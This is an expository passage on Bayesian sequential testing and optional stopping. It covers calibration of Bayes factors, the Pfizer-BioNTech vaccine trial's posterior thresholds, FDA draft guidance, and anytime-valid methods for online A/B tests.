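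Gunel and Dickey, who devised the priors for this test in 1974, meant them to represent one person's beliefs. If learning the total sample size changes her beliefs about the voting rates, it must also change her odds between the two hypotheses. When she makes both changes, her posterior is the same under every sampling scheme. Researchers who use the test as a default change the prior on the rates but keep even odds between the hypotheses, so their posteriors depend on the scheme.

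### The exception for an unknown variance

De Heide and Grünwald reserve type 0 for priors that give strong calibration, such as the right Haar prior on the unknown standard deviation $\sigma$ in the t-test. This prior integrates to infinity, so $\sigma$ cannot be drawn from it. Instead, they fixed $\sigma$ at particular values and drew only the effect size from its own prior. The posterior odds were calibrated at every value of $\sigma$ they tried.

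Hendriksen and colleagues proved that this holds for every $\sigma$. The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for the ratios between observations, whose distribution does not depend on $\sigma$ once the effect size is given. The proof of calibration therefore applies to it, as the bound on false positives did.

For this to work, the stopping rule must also depend only on the ratios. "Stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20" qualifies, but "stop when the sum of the squared observations reaches 20" does not, because changing the units from metres to centimetres would change when the experimenter stops. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and she uses the sum of squares. If the effect size comes from the Cauchy prior, the first observation stops her in about 15 percent of runs, but if the mean is zero, it stops her in only 8 runs in a million. Stopping at once is therefore overwhelming evidence for $H_1$, yet the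 Bayes factor after one observation is always 1, because there are no ratios yet. She is in effect stopping on private knowledge, since her rule uses information about the scale that her Bayes factor leaves out.

The exception covers only certain nuisance parameters, such as an unknown scale or a common mean. It never covers the effect size, because $H_0$ fixes it and only $H_1$ gives it a prior. The exception is enough to control false positives when every free parameter of the null hypothesis has a type 0 prior, as in the t-test. According to de Heide and Grünwald, the default t-test, analysis of variance and regression test all control false positives under optional stopping, but the default test for two-by-two tables does not. Grünwald and others have since built tests that give this protection for composite null hypotheses in general.

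A researcher can also choose the stopping threshold based on its error rates, without interpreting the posterior odds. Schönbrodt and colleagues did this for the Bayesian t-test in 2017, in simulations that de Heide and Grünwald report. If the researcher takes at least 20 observations and then stops when the odds reach 7 to 1 in either direction, she misses fewer than 4 percent of effects of size 0.3 or larger. On average, she needs considerably fewer observations than with an ordinary t-test with similar error rates.

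### The subjective Bayesian's answer

A subjective Bayesian can reply that the simulations with a fixed mean aren't relevant to her. If she knew that the mean was either 0 or 0.3, she would use those two simple hypotheses, and her odds would be calibrated again. Since she doesn't know this, she averages over the means she considers possible, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Dennis Lindley argued in 1957 that someone who decides in this way and ignores the stopping rule will not, on average, be in error.

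De Heide and Grünwald accept this for anyone whose prior really describes her beliefs. But they asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior for a proportion whether they would take a bet that is favourable under that prior, and most said no. The bet pays 11 cents if the true proportion is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, costs 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of 1/2, and otherwise pays nothing.

They add that de Finetti and Savage both regarded a person's stated prior as vague. De Finetti thought people should also work out what happens under priors close to their own. Someone who does this after an early stop will find that her conclusion depends heavily on how much weight she gave to large effects. Sanborn and Hills recommend the same kind of check to journal reviewers. They point out that a narrower prior under $H_1$ makes it harder to stop with convincing evidence for a false null hypothesis,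 but also increases the amount of data needed to support a true one.

Rouder's advice was more cautious than his title, *No problem for Bayesians*. He told researchers to choose their models carefully and suggested that they state their stopping rule before collecting data. Neither step is necessary for the posterior to be correct under a prior the researcher believes, but stating the rule lets readers work out the rule's error rates at whatever true effect they find plausible.

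### Kruschke's coins

*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) describes simulations that John Kruschke published in 2015. Kruschke compared the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that its probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 flips and stopped each one when the Bayes factor reached 3 in either direction. With a fair coin, this rule falsely rejected fairness in just over 20 percent of the sequences.

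That may seem high for a method that handles optional stopping, but a Bayes factor of 3 is weak evidence, and Kerridge's bound for it is 1/3. Most of the errors happen almost at once. After four identical flips, the Bayes factor against fairness is

$$\frac{1/5}{(1/2)^4}=3.2 ,$$

so the experimenter stops and rejects. A fair coin gives four identical flips one time in eight, which accounts for more than half of the false rejections.

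When the true probability of heads was 0.65, the Bayes factor rule falsely accepted fairness in about 40 percent of sequences. This is above the bound of 1/3 but doesn't contradict it, because the rival hypothesis is composite and the bound holds only on average over all its possible biases. The rule often accepts a modestly biased coin as fair but rarely a strongly biased one. Seven heads in the first 14 flips are enough for the experimenter to accept fairness, and a coin with a 0.65 probability of heads gives that result about 11 percent of the time.

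Kruschke also found that when the rule rejects fairness, the share of heads at the stopping point tends to lie further from 1/2 than the true probability does. If the experiment stops after four flips, all heads, the share is 1. He therefore prefers to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of its value. The experimenter keeps flipping until her 95 percent posterior interval for the probability of heads is narrower than a target width. She then accepts the coin as practically fair if the interval lies inside a chosen range, such as 0.45 to 0.55, rejects fairness if it lies wholly outside, and otherwise leaves the question open.

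Kazin tested this rule on a fair coin with a target width of 0.08. The rule never falsely rejected fairness but left 62 percent of experiments undecided. Both results follow from the widths. The interval reaches the target width after about 600 flips, when it extends 0.04 to either side of the estimate. The rule then rejects fairness only if the estimate is at least 0.09 from 1/2, which is more than four standard errors. It accepts fairness only if the estimate is within 0.01 of 1/2, which happens in about 38 percent of samples.

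Kazin proposes that the experimenter continue until the interval is both narrow enough and decisive. For the fair coin, this reduced the share of undecided experiments to 2 percent, and there were still no false rejections. The median experiment took only 5 percent more flips. If the experimenter drops the precision target and stops as soon as the interval is decisive, with a minimum of 30 flips, she wrongly rejects a fair coin about 6 percent of the time.

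## The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine trial: posterior thresholds at interim analyses

Organisers of large drug trials usually fix their stopping rules in advance. In a group sequential design, a committee examines the results at a few planned interim analyses and may end the trial early. The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine used a Bayesian version, in which success at each analysis required a high posterior probability that the vaccine worked. But the designers chose the thresholds to limit the Type I error rate.

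The trial randomly assigned about 43,500 people to vaccine or placebo in equal numbers and counted the Covid-19 cases that began at least a week after the second dose. Vaccine efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness. Senn (2021) explains that when the groups are equal in size, the estimate is one minus the ratio of vaccine cases to placebo cases. The estimate cannot exceed 100 percent, but it has no lower limit, because a harmful vaccine could multiply the number of cases. Under its protocol, Pfizer's *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, the trial tested whether efficacy was above 30 percent.

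### The prior and the planned looks

Let $\theta$ be the probability that a given case comes from the vaccine group. If efficacy is $VE$, vaccinated people fall ill at $1-VE$ times the placebo rate, so

$$\theta=\frac{1-VE}{2-VE}.$$

A vaccine with no efficacy has $\theta=1/2$, and one with 30 percent efficacy has $\theta=7/17$, or about 0.412. Each new case is like a ball drawn from an urn in which an unknown share $\theta$ of the balls are red. The infection rate in the population affects how quickly cases arrive, but not $\theta$.

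The prior for $\theta$ was a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. After $v$ cases in the vaccine group and $p$ in the placebo group, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with $a+v$ in place of $a$ and $b+p$ in place of $b$. The prior therefore acts like a few imaginary cases, which *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) calls "pseudo-counts".

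Pfizer chose $a=0.700102$ and $b=1$, so the prior carried less weight than two observed cases. Its mean for $\theta$ corresponds to an efficacy of 30 percent, which the protocol calls pessimistic. But the prior is very spread out, with a probability of 54 percent that efficacy is above 30 percent, 19 percent that it is above 90 percent, and 38 percent that the vaccine makes Covid-19 more likely. Few people running the trial can have believed the last figure, so the prior is better understood as a convenient default than as anyone's opinion.

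The protocol planned four interim analyses and a final one. Success required a posterior probability above 0.995 at an interim analysis, or above 0.986 at the final one. The table gives these thresholds as case counts, along with the chance of first succeeding at each analysis for two values of the true efficacy.

| Total cases | Success if vaccine cases are at most | Futility if vaccine cases are at least | Chance of success here if efficacy is 30% | Chance of success here if efficacy is 60% |
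|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 15 | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| 62 | 15 | 26 | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| 92 | 25 | 35 | 0.2% | 17.5% |
| 120 | 35 | none | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| 164 | 53 | none | 0.7% | 22.0% |

At the first look, suppose that 6 of the 32 cases are in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group. The posterior has $a=6.7001$ and $b=27$, so

$$P(VE>30\%\mid 6{:}26)=\frac{\int_0^{7/17}\theta^{5.7001}(1-\theta)^{26}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{5.7001}(1-\theta)^{26}\,d\theta}\approx0.9965 ,$$

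which is above 0.995. With a split of 7 to 25, the probability is 0.989, and the trial continues. The same probability would have been enough at the final analysis.

### The change of plan and the result

After talks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the companies dropped the first interim analysis, planned for 32 cases, and decided to wait for at least 62. Fortune (2020) reported that medical experts had disagreed about analysing the data so early. According to Pfizer (2020), the count had reached 94 by the time the talks ended, and an independent committee analysed all 94 cases on 8 November.

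The company announced an efficacy above 90 percent without saying how the 94 cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups. With groups of equal size, at most 8 of the cases could have been in the vaccine group. A spokesperson told the trade journalist Castaneda that the result had passed the nearest planned boundary, an estimated efficacy of 62.7 percent at 92 cases.

Reducing the number of interim analyses did not change the posterior, provided the people who decided on it had not seen how the cases were split between the vaccine and placebo groups. If they had, they would have been acting on private knowledge. The reduction did lower the Type I error rate, because there were fewer chances of a false success.

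The trial also continued after it had succeeded, to collect more data. The final analysis covered 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Estimated efficacy was 95 percent, with a 95 percent posterior interval from 90.3 to 97.6 percent, and the posterior probability that efficacy exceeded 30 percent was above 0.9999. With a result this strong, any reasonable prior or threshold would have led to the same decision. The choice of thresholds matters more for a vaccine whose efficacy is closer to 30 percent.

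### One threshold, two error rates

If the vaccine's efficacy were exactly 30 percent, the trial would have had a 0.6 percent chance of declaring success at the first look and a 2.1 percent chance of declaring it at any of the five. Each look adds to this Type I error rate, but the posterior is still calibrated at every look when efficacies are drawn from the prior.

Suppose every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the vaccine works if $\theta<1/2$. The experimenter looks after 10, 20 and 30 cases and declares success if the posterior probability that the vaccine works is at least 0.99. Success therefore requires at most 1, 4 and 8 cases in the vaccine group at the three looks, respectively.

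| Looks so far | False success if the vaccine does nothing | Successes in which the vaccine works, with $\theta$ drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 1.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 and 20 cases | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 10, 20 and 30 cases | 2.0% | 99.7% |

The rate in the middle column almost doubles over three looks, and with no limit on looks it would rise to 100 percent, as with Armitage's normal mean. The share of successes that are real, in the last column, stays the same because extra looks also find more vaccines that work. But that share is accurate only if the prior is, and it would be lower if most candidate vaccines did almost nothing.

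To control the error rate in the middle column instead, a designer can simulate thousands of trials with the efficacy fixed at the null value, count the successes, and raise the thresholds until no more than 2.5 percent succeed. With a weak prior, a posterior threshold of 0.975 gives an error rate of about 2.5 percent for a single look and about 7 percent for five equally spaced looks. The designer cannot add up the error rates of the separate looks because later looks reuse the data from earlier ones. For a design as simple as the vaccine trial's, a computer can calculate the error rate exactly from the possible case splits, but more complicated designs usually need simulation.

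Most trials also have a nuisance parameter that the vaccine trial avoided. When an analysis compares event rates in two groups, the Type I error rate depends on the unknown event rate in the control group. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) shows that the error rate can peak at a control-group rate other than the one the designers assumed. Calibrated thresholds therefore limit the error rate only over the range of control-group rates that the designers checked.

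### Predictive probability of success

The protocol also allowed the organisers to stop the trial for futility, meaning that success had become too unlikely. They could stop at any of the first three interim analyses if the predictive probability of success, which is the probability that the trial will eventually succeed given the data so far, was below 5 percent, but they did not have to.

Suppose that 35 of the first 92 cases are in the vaccine group. Success at the final analysis requires at most 53 vaccine cases out of 164, so at most 18 of the next 72 cases can be in the vaccine group. Given $\theta$, the number of vaccine cases among those 72 is binomial, and averaging over the posterior for $\theta$ gives a 4.7 percent probability that it will be 18 or fewer. With 34 vaccine cases instead of 35, the probability of success is 9.1 percent, so the futility boundary is at 35.

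The trial can meet the futility criterion even if the vaccine has not failed. When 35 of the first 92 cases are in the vaccine group, the posterior probability that efficacy exceeds 30 percent is still about 73 percent, but the 72 remaining cases are unlikely to raise it above 98.6 percent.

Like the posterior, the predictive probability is a martingale because it is a conditional expectation, in this case of a variable that equals 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it does not. Suppose 34 of the first 91 cases are in the vaccine group. With probability 0.374, the next case will also be in the vaccine group and the predictive probability will fall to 4.7 percent. Otherwise, it will rise to 9.1 percent. The weighted average of these two values is 7.5 percent, the current predictive probability. The bound on persistence also applies, so from 4.7 percent, the chance of ever climbing back to 50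 percent is at most 9.4 percent.

These are averages under the prior. For a vaccine with a fixed efficacy of 50 percent, which is more than the trial required, the protocol's figures imply that about 24 percent of trials would reach a futility boundary.

### Does early stopping exaggerate the effect?

The raw estimate from a trial that stops early is usually too high. To succeed at 32 cases, the vaccine needed an observed efficacy of at least 76.9 percent. If its true efficacy were 60 percent, 15 percent of trials would stop at that analysis, and all of them would overestimate the efficacy by at least 16.9 points.

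The posterior mean of $\theta$, which is a Doob martingale, corrects this on average over the prior. If the experimenter stops the small trial with 1 vaccine case out of 10, the raw estimate of $\theta$ is 0.1, but the posterior mean is 2/12, or about 0.17.

This does not prevent overestimation when a vaccine's efficacy is fixed. With 6 of 32 cases in the vaccine group in the Pfizer trial, the posterior mean of $\theta$ is 0.199, which corresponds to an efficacy of 75 percent. The prior is too weak to lower the estimate much, so if the true efficacy were 60 percent, the estimate would still be too high. With the 170 cases of the final analysis, the prior lowers the estimate only from 95.1 to 94.7 percent.

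The posterior mean of efficacy is not a martingale until the first case occurs in the placebo group. A martingale needs finite means, and efficacy has no finite mean under Pfizer's prior, because efficacy has no lower limit and the prior gives too much weight to extremely harmful vaccines.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, published as a draft for comment in January 2026, covers trials whose main conclusion comes from a Bayesian analysis. It discusses success criteria of the form $\Pr(d>a)>c$, where $d$ is the size of the treatment effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and $c$ is the required posterior probability. It recommends that a trial with interim analyses specify a criterion for each one, but its recommendations are not binding.

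According to the draft, calibration to a Type I error rate may be appropriate when researchers use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design rather than to combine several sources of information, and it may also be useful when the prior is noninformative. The usual one-sided limit is 2.5 percent across all looks and endpoints. Simulations should cover the plausible range of assumptions, including the background rate of the outcome. The vaccine trial had a weak prior and several looks, so it is the kind of design this part of the draft describes.

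The draft allows the posterior to be read directly when the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial. A posterior probability of 0.98 that the drug works then leaves a 0.02 probability that it does not, and the FDA and the sponsor have to decide whether that is small enough. This approach suits trials that use earlier data, though the draft does not restrict it to them. A sponsor can also propose thresholds that minimise an expected loss, by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one, much as one weighs mistakes against the cost of draws in Wald's problem.

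If the FDA and the sponsor agree not to calibrate, other measures replace the Type I error rate and ordinary power. Bayesian power is the probability of success averaged over a prior. The probability of a correct decision is the share of successful trials in which the drug really works. Sponsors can calculate both under several "design priors". These may differ from the prior used in the final analysis, and some should be pessimistic. According to the draft, the prior matters most when the sample is small, including at an early interim analysis.

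The share of successes that are false can be far from the Type I error rate. In a design with a Type I error rate of 2.5 percent and a power of 80 percent, 3 percent of successes are false if half the drugs tested work, but 22 percent are false if only one in ten works. Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, study how such measures relate to one another and to their frequentist counterparts.

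Most Bayesian trials submitted to the FDA have used calibration, according to *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026). *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) finds that designs chosen to maximise expected utility have higher Type I error rates. Regulators are likely to be most open to these designs for rare diseases and for extending adult results to children, according to the same paper.

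### Three views of the threshold

A frequentist wants a limit on false approvals that holds even if everyone is wrong about how often drugs work. A regulator has reason not to rely on the prior, because the sponsor chooses it and profits from success. However, a limit on false approvals does not measure how likely a particular drug is to work once it has succeeded in its trial.

A subjective Bayesian replies that doctors and patients need this last probability. Ji reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to "wedding" Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates for this reason. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* goes further and argues that a vaccine trial could monitor its posterior openly and continuously, stopping once the probability of sufficient efficacy passed a level such as 0.95 or 0.99. This is coherent for anyone who believes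 the prior, but a prior that gives the vaccine a 38 percent chance of causing more illness would need replacing first.

The calibrated position uses the posterior to summarise the data but chooses the threshold by its error rate, which gives a regulator who distrusts the prior a familiar guarantee. However, the threshold no longer has a direct meaning. Pfizer's 0.995 was chosen to control the error rate for the planned number of looks, and a different number of looks would have required a different figure. It was not a judgement that a 1-in-200 chance of failure was acceptable. There can also be a Bayesian reason for a stricter threshold early on, because the trial can still gather a lot of useful data.

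Calibrating the threshold to a fixed Type I error rate causes more trouble when the prior contains earlier data. Suppose the earlier data are half the size of the new trial and their estimate is one standard error above zero. With a posterior threshold of 0.975, the new trial's result has to be only 1.69 standard errors above zero, so the Type I error rate is 4.5 percent. To restore 2.5 percent, the designer has to raise the threshold to 0.985. The new result then has to be 1.96 standard errors above zero, the same as without the earlier data.

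*Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (Mariani, Golchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating two thresholds at every look, one that reproduces the frequentist test and one that lets the earlier data affect the decision but allows a higher Type I error rate. It also finds that, unless the designer limits their weight, earlier data have the most influence at the first looks, because the new trial still has few results of its own.

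The statistics blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes the FDA's draft as disappointing for listing calibration first, but the alternatives that follow as more encouraging. The draft's division is reasonable, because a sponsor loses little by calibrating a default prior, while strictly calibrating a prior built from good evidence discards that evidence.

### Fixed thresholds and early looks

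Two designs with the same overall Type I error rate can distribute that error very differently across their analyses. In *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the common Bayesian practice of using the same posterior threshold at every analysis. They redesigned HYPRESS, a German trial of hydrocortisone for patients with severe sepsis, with two interim analyses and a final one. A threshold of 0.9890 at all three analyses kept the overall Type I error rate at 2.5 percent.

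If the drug had no effect, this design would stop for success at the first look with probability 0.0103. That probability is 0.0013 for the Haybittle–Peto rule, which requires about three standard errors at interim looks, and 0.0001 for the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which is very strict at first and relaxes later. Most published group sequential trials use the O'Brien–Fleming rule. The Bayesian design behaved almost exactly like Pocock's rule, which uses the same cutoff at every look, because with a weak prior, a posterior of 0.9890 always corresponds to about 2.3 standard errors, however few patients the trial has treated.

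The early looks also have a benefit. If hydrocortisone worked as well as the designers assumed, the trial would meet the fixed threshold at the first look 29 percent of the time. He and colleagues consider the rule too aggressive for a trial meant to confirm that a drug works, because early random fluctuations can cause premature conclusions and exaggerated estimates. They attribute these problems to the decision rule, not to Bayesian inference.

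Their first remedy is a higher threshold in the first half of the trial and a lower one in the second half. They tested it with four interim analyses and at most 368 patients. A fixed threshold of 0.9920 gave 80.1 percent power. Thresholds of 0.9982 early and 0.9880 later raised power to 83.4 percent with almost the same Type I error rate, but when the drug worked, the average trial needed 256 patients instead of 242. Pfizer's thresholds of 0.995 and 0.986 were a milder version of the same idea, although the vaccine trial kept the higher threshold until the final analysis.

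Their other remedy is to stop a trial for success at an interim analysis only if the predictive probability of success at the final analysis is high enough. A strong early result then counts for less, because the many patients' results still to come could reverse it. In the HYPRESS setting, both remedies gave more power than the fixed threshold, and at early looks they used up the permitted error rate about as slowly as the O'Brien–Fleming rule.

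A more sceptical prior would also make early stopping harder. Suppose the trial has three equally spaced looks, and the prior is centred on no effect and carries as much information as the data at the first look. To reach a posterior probability of 0.9890, the estimated effect must then be about 3.2 standard errors from zero at the first look, 2.8 at the second and 2.6 at the last. A Bayesian who shares the worry about early results can therefore express it in the prior and use the same threshold at every look.

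## Online A/B tests: continuous monitoring with a bounded error rate

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares how often visitors to each version sign up or buy something. A drug trial has a few planned analyses, but a dashboard updates the A/B comparison as visitors arrive, so staff can check it at any moment. They often stop the test when the new version looks better. If they stop as soon as an ordinary significance test favors it, they will declare success for many changes that have no effect.

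A large company runs hundreds of online tests, so it can estimate from its own records how often a change has a real effect. It can then use that estimate as its prior instead of an opinion or a default, an advantage that most research lacks.

### Posterior odds on a live dashboard

In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) prove that posterior odds stay calibrated when staff stop a test because of the data. Among tests stopped when the odds of a real effect are 9 to 1, nine out of ten have a real effect. The same calibration held in Rouder's simulations, and it doesn't require independent observations. If one person views a page many times, for example, the analyst can add up each person's activity before computing the likelihoods.

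The theorem requires that the decision to stop depend only on data already seen, that the Bayes factor use all of those data, and that the prior odds be correct.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated tests of up to 100 observations each. Half have no effect, and half have an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The odds of an effect start even, and a test produces a winner if they reach 9 to 1, so at most 10 percent of winners should be false. When the tests were checked only at the end, 1.8 percent of those with no effect produced a winner, and 3.7 percent of all winners were false. When they were checked after every observation, those figures rose to 6.0 percent and 9 percent.

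Early stopping therefore more than tripled the rate of false positives, but the share of declared winners that were false stayed within its limit. With a single look, that share was far below the limit because many tests ended with odds well above 9. Early stopping also found 59.9 percent of the real effects, compared with 46.5 percent for a single look, and needed only about 55 observations on average.

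### False positives and false claims

The false discovery rate is the share of announced winners that are false. As with drug trials, it can be high even when the Type I error rate is low.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests like the simulated ones. The table applies the simulated rates when half of the changes have a real effect and when only a tenth do.

| Real effects in 1,000 tests | Rule | Real winners | False winners | Share of winners that are false |
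|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Bayes factor of 9 at the end | 233 | 9 | 4% |
| 500 | Stop at a Bayes factor of 9 | 300 | 30 | 9% |
| 100 | Bayes factor of 9 at the end | 47 | 16 | 26% |
| 100 | Stop at a Bayes factor of 9 | 60 | 54 | 47% |
| 100 | Stop at a Bayes factor of 81 | about 16 | 1 or 2 | 9% |

When staff stop at a Bayes factor of 9, the Type I error rate is 6 percent in both cases (30 out of 500 ineffective changes, or 54 out of 900). But if only 100 changes work and the dashboard still uses even prior odds, it will show odds of at least 9 to 1 for every winner, although nearly half of the winners are false. With the correct prior odds of 1 to 9, the Bayes factor must reach 81 for the posterior odds to reach 9 to 1. This brings the share of false winners back under 10 percent, but few real effects reach that threshold within 100 observations.

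The case with few real effects is more realistic. Deng and colleagues report that the prior odds of a real effect are below 0.2 for most of the metrics that companies track. They recommend controlling the Type I error rate where a single false positive has serious consequences, as in a clinical trial, and the false discovery rate where a company makes many small decisions and cares about the overall result.

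### Learning the prior from past tests

To estimate the prior for a metric, Deng and colleagues assume that a share $p$ of changes have a real effect, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $V$, and that the rest have none. Nobody knows which past tests had a real effect, so the analyst starts with guesses for $p$ and $V$ and improves them in rounds. In each round, she uses the current guesses to compute the posterior probability that each past test had a real effect. She sets $p$ to the average of these probabilities, then estimates $V^2$ from the squared observed effects, weighting each test by its posterior probability and subtracting the part due to noise.

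Setting $p$ to the average posterior works because posteriors computed from the correct prior must average to that prior. If $p$ is too high for the data, the posteriors average less than $p$, so the next round lowers $p$.

This assumes that past tests resemble the present one. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, an overview by two members of Spotify's experimentation team, describes how that assumption can fail. If a company has kept only its successful tests, the estimate of $p$ rises to nearly 1. If it pools two teams whose changes succeed at different rates, the estimate is too high for one team and too low for the other. Metrics that are easy to move and metrics that hardly ever move also need separate priors. The estimates become stable after about 200 past tests, but more records with the same bias don't remove it.

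### When the theorem does not apply

Some common habits break the theorem's other conditions because the day an analyst reports is not a stopping time. When a test reaches its planned end without a winner, she may rerun the data as if she had been monitoring them and report an earlier day when the odds passed 9 to 1. Or she may look back over the whole test and choose the most favourable day.

A team may also revise a feature and test it again until some version wins, counting only the last test. If the tests were exact repetitions, the analyst could multiply their likelihood ratios. Deng and colleagues say that combining evidence from tests of different versions is an unsolved problem.

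They also advise against early stopping when the effect may vary over the week. A test that ends on Wednesday can miss a change that helps only at weekends, so they suggest running tests for whole weeks. They recommend continuous monitoring to shut down a version that is harming users.

### Ville's inequality

A company without reliable records can still limit false positives. If the null hypothesis is simple, the Bayes factor is a test martingale under it, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. For any test martingale $M_t$, Ville's inequality is

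$$P_0\!\left(M_t\ge\frac1\alpha\ \text{for some }t\right)\le\alpha .$$

To prove it, suppose the experimenter stops when $M_t$ first reaches $1/\alpha$. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has a mean of at most 1 at any stopping time. The runs that reach $1/\alpha$ contribute at least $1/\alpha$ times their probability to that mean, so their probability is at most $\alpha$. If the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis only when the Bayes factor reaches 20, the Type I error rate is at most 5 percent, however often the experimenter checks the results.

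*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains test martingales as bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality. When the null is a single distribution, every test martingale is the likelihood ratio of some alternative to the null, so this is the same bound that Kerridge found for Bayes factors.

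The gambling story also explains why the guarantee holds even if the prior on the effect size is wrong. A Bayes factor averages likelihood ratios over a prior, which amounts to dividing the stake among bets on different effect sizes. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet is fair, so the total is fair however the gambler divides her money. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the prior's weights need not represent beliefs or frequencies.

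When there is a real effect, a test with a poorly chosen prior takes longer to detect it. In simulations from *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, the true effect was 0.2 standard deviations. The test needed an average of 502 observations per group with a prior of that spread, 560 with a prior half as wide, and 525 with one twice as wide. The Type I error rate stayed below 2 percent for all three priors. The prior must be fixed in advance, which rules out default priors that change with the sample size.

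### Counting signups at Netflix

The simplest null hypothesis in a test of two versions of a signup page is that both have the same signup rate, but that rate is unknown and changes with the day of the week or a new promotion. Also, systems record a signup when it happens but record nothing when a visitor decides against it. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) avoids both problems by counting only signups.

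If half of the visitors see each version and the versions are equally good, the next signup is equally likely to come from either one, whatever the signup rate is at that moment. The null hypothesis is now simple because it fixes this probability at 1/2. The vaccine trial used the same method by counting which group each case came from.

Suppose that under $H_1$ the new page's share of signups is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $a$ signups from the new page and $b$ from the old one, with $n=a+b$, the Bayes factor is

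$$B_n=\frac{2^n\,a!\,b!}{(n+1)!}.$$

If the first 100 signups split 61 to 39, an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.035, which is significant at the 5 percent level, but the Bayes factor is only 1.4. It first exceeds 20 at a split of 66 to 34, where it is 21.6. Most changes to a page have small effects, so Lindon and Malek suggest a prior that puts more weight on shares close to the null value. They also show that if the versions differ, the logarithm of the Bayes factor eventually grows in proportion to the number of signups, so the test is certain to find the difference given enough signups.

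The same method can check the experiment itself. In a test meant to send half of its visitors to each version, a software fault may send more to one version or lose some visitors' records. Monitoring the split with a Bayes factor can reveal the fault while the test is still running.

### E-processes for composite null hypotheses

Counting signups removed the unknown rate, but many null hypotheses that allow several distributions can't be simplified this way. For those, a Bayes factor limits the false positive rate only on average over the prior on the distributions within the null.

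An e-process gives the bound for every distribution in the null. It is a nonnegative process whose mean is at most 1 at every stopping time under each of those distributions. We can build one by running a separate fair bet against each distribution on the same data and reporting, at each time, the smallest amount of money in any of the bets. If one of these distributions is true, the reported amount never exceeds the money in the bet against it, so Ville's inequality applies.

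For example, suppose the null hypothesis allows the new page's share of signups to be 1/2 or 1/4, and the alternative is 3/4. After eight signups from the new page and two from the old one, the likelihood ratio is 6.4 against a share of 1/2 and 729 against a share of 1/4. The e-process is the smaller number, 6.4. A Bayes factor that gives the two null values equal weight is 12.7, because the data are so unlikely under 1/4 that it adds almost nothing to the null's average likelihood. If the true share is 1/2, this Bayes factor can be almost twice the likelihood ratio, so Ville's inequality guarantees only that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 10 percent.

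The e-process is safer but slower, because it needs enough evidence against the null distribution that is hardest to rule out. Even when the null is a single distribution, a guarantee that covers every stopping time requires more data than one for a fixed sample size. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that they all contain the true mean. For normal data with a known standard deviation, the interval after 100 observations extends 3.3 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. An experimenter would need about 306 observations to make it as narrow as the ordinary interval is after 100.

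In return, her guarantee also covers some moments that are not stopping times. The same paper shows that limiting the chance of a false claim at every stopping time is equivalent to limiting the chance of ever making one. If the null hypothesis is true, an analyst who looks back and picks the day with the highest Bayes factor therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of finding a value of 20 or more. But the posterior odds on that day are not calibrated, as with any reported maximum.

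### A simulation with 100 looks

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) compares ordinary testing with an e-process in simulated studies of a reading app, 20,000 with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. In each study, half of the pupils use the app, and the experimenter checks the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, for 100 looks.

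When the app had no effect, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6 percent of studies. The rate had reached 19.5 percent by 100 pupils per group. Stopping when the e-process reached 20 produced a false positive in 2.2 percent of studies. The null hypothesis here is simple, so the e-process is an ordinary Bayes factor. It uses a normal prior with standard deviation 0.5.

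The rate was below 5 percent partly because Ville's inequality covers monitoring that never ends, whereas these studies stopped at 1,000 pupils per group. The e-process could also pass 20 between looks and fall back before the next one. According to Patra and Jha, spreading the prior over effects far from those that occur makes the test even more conservative.

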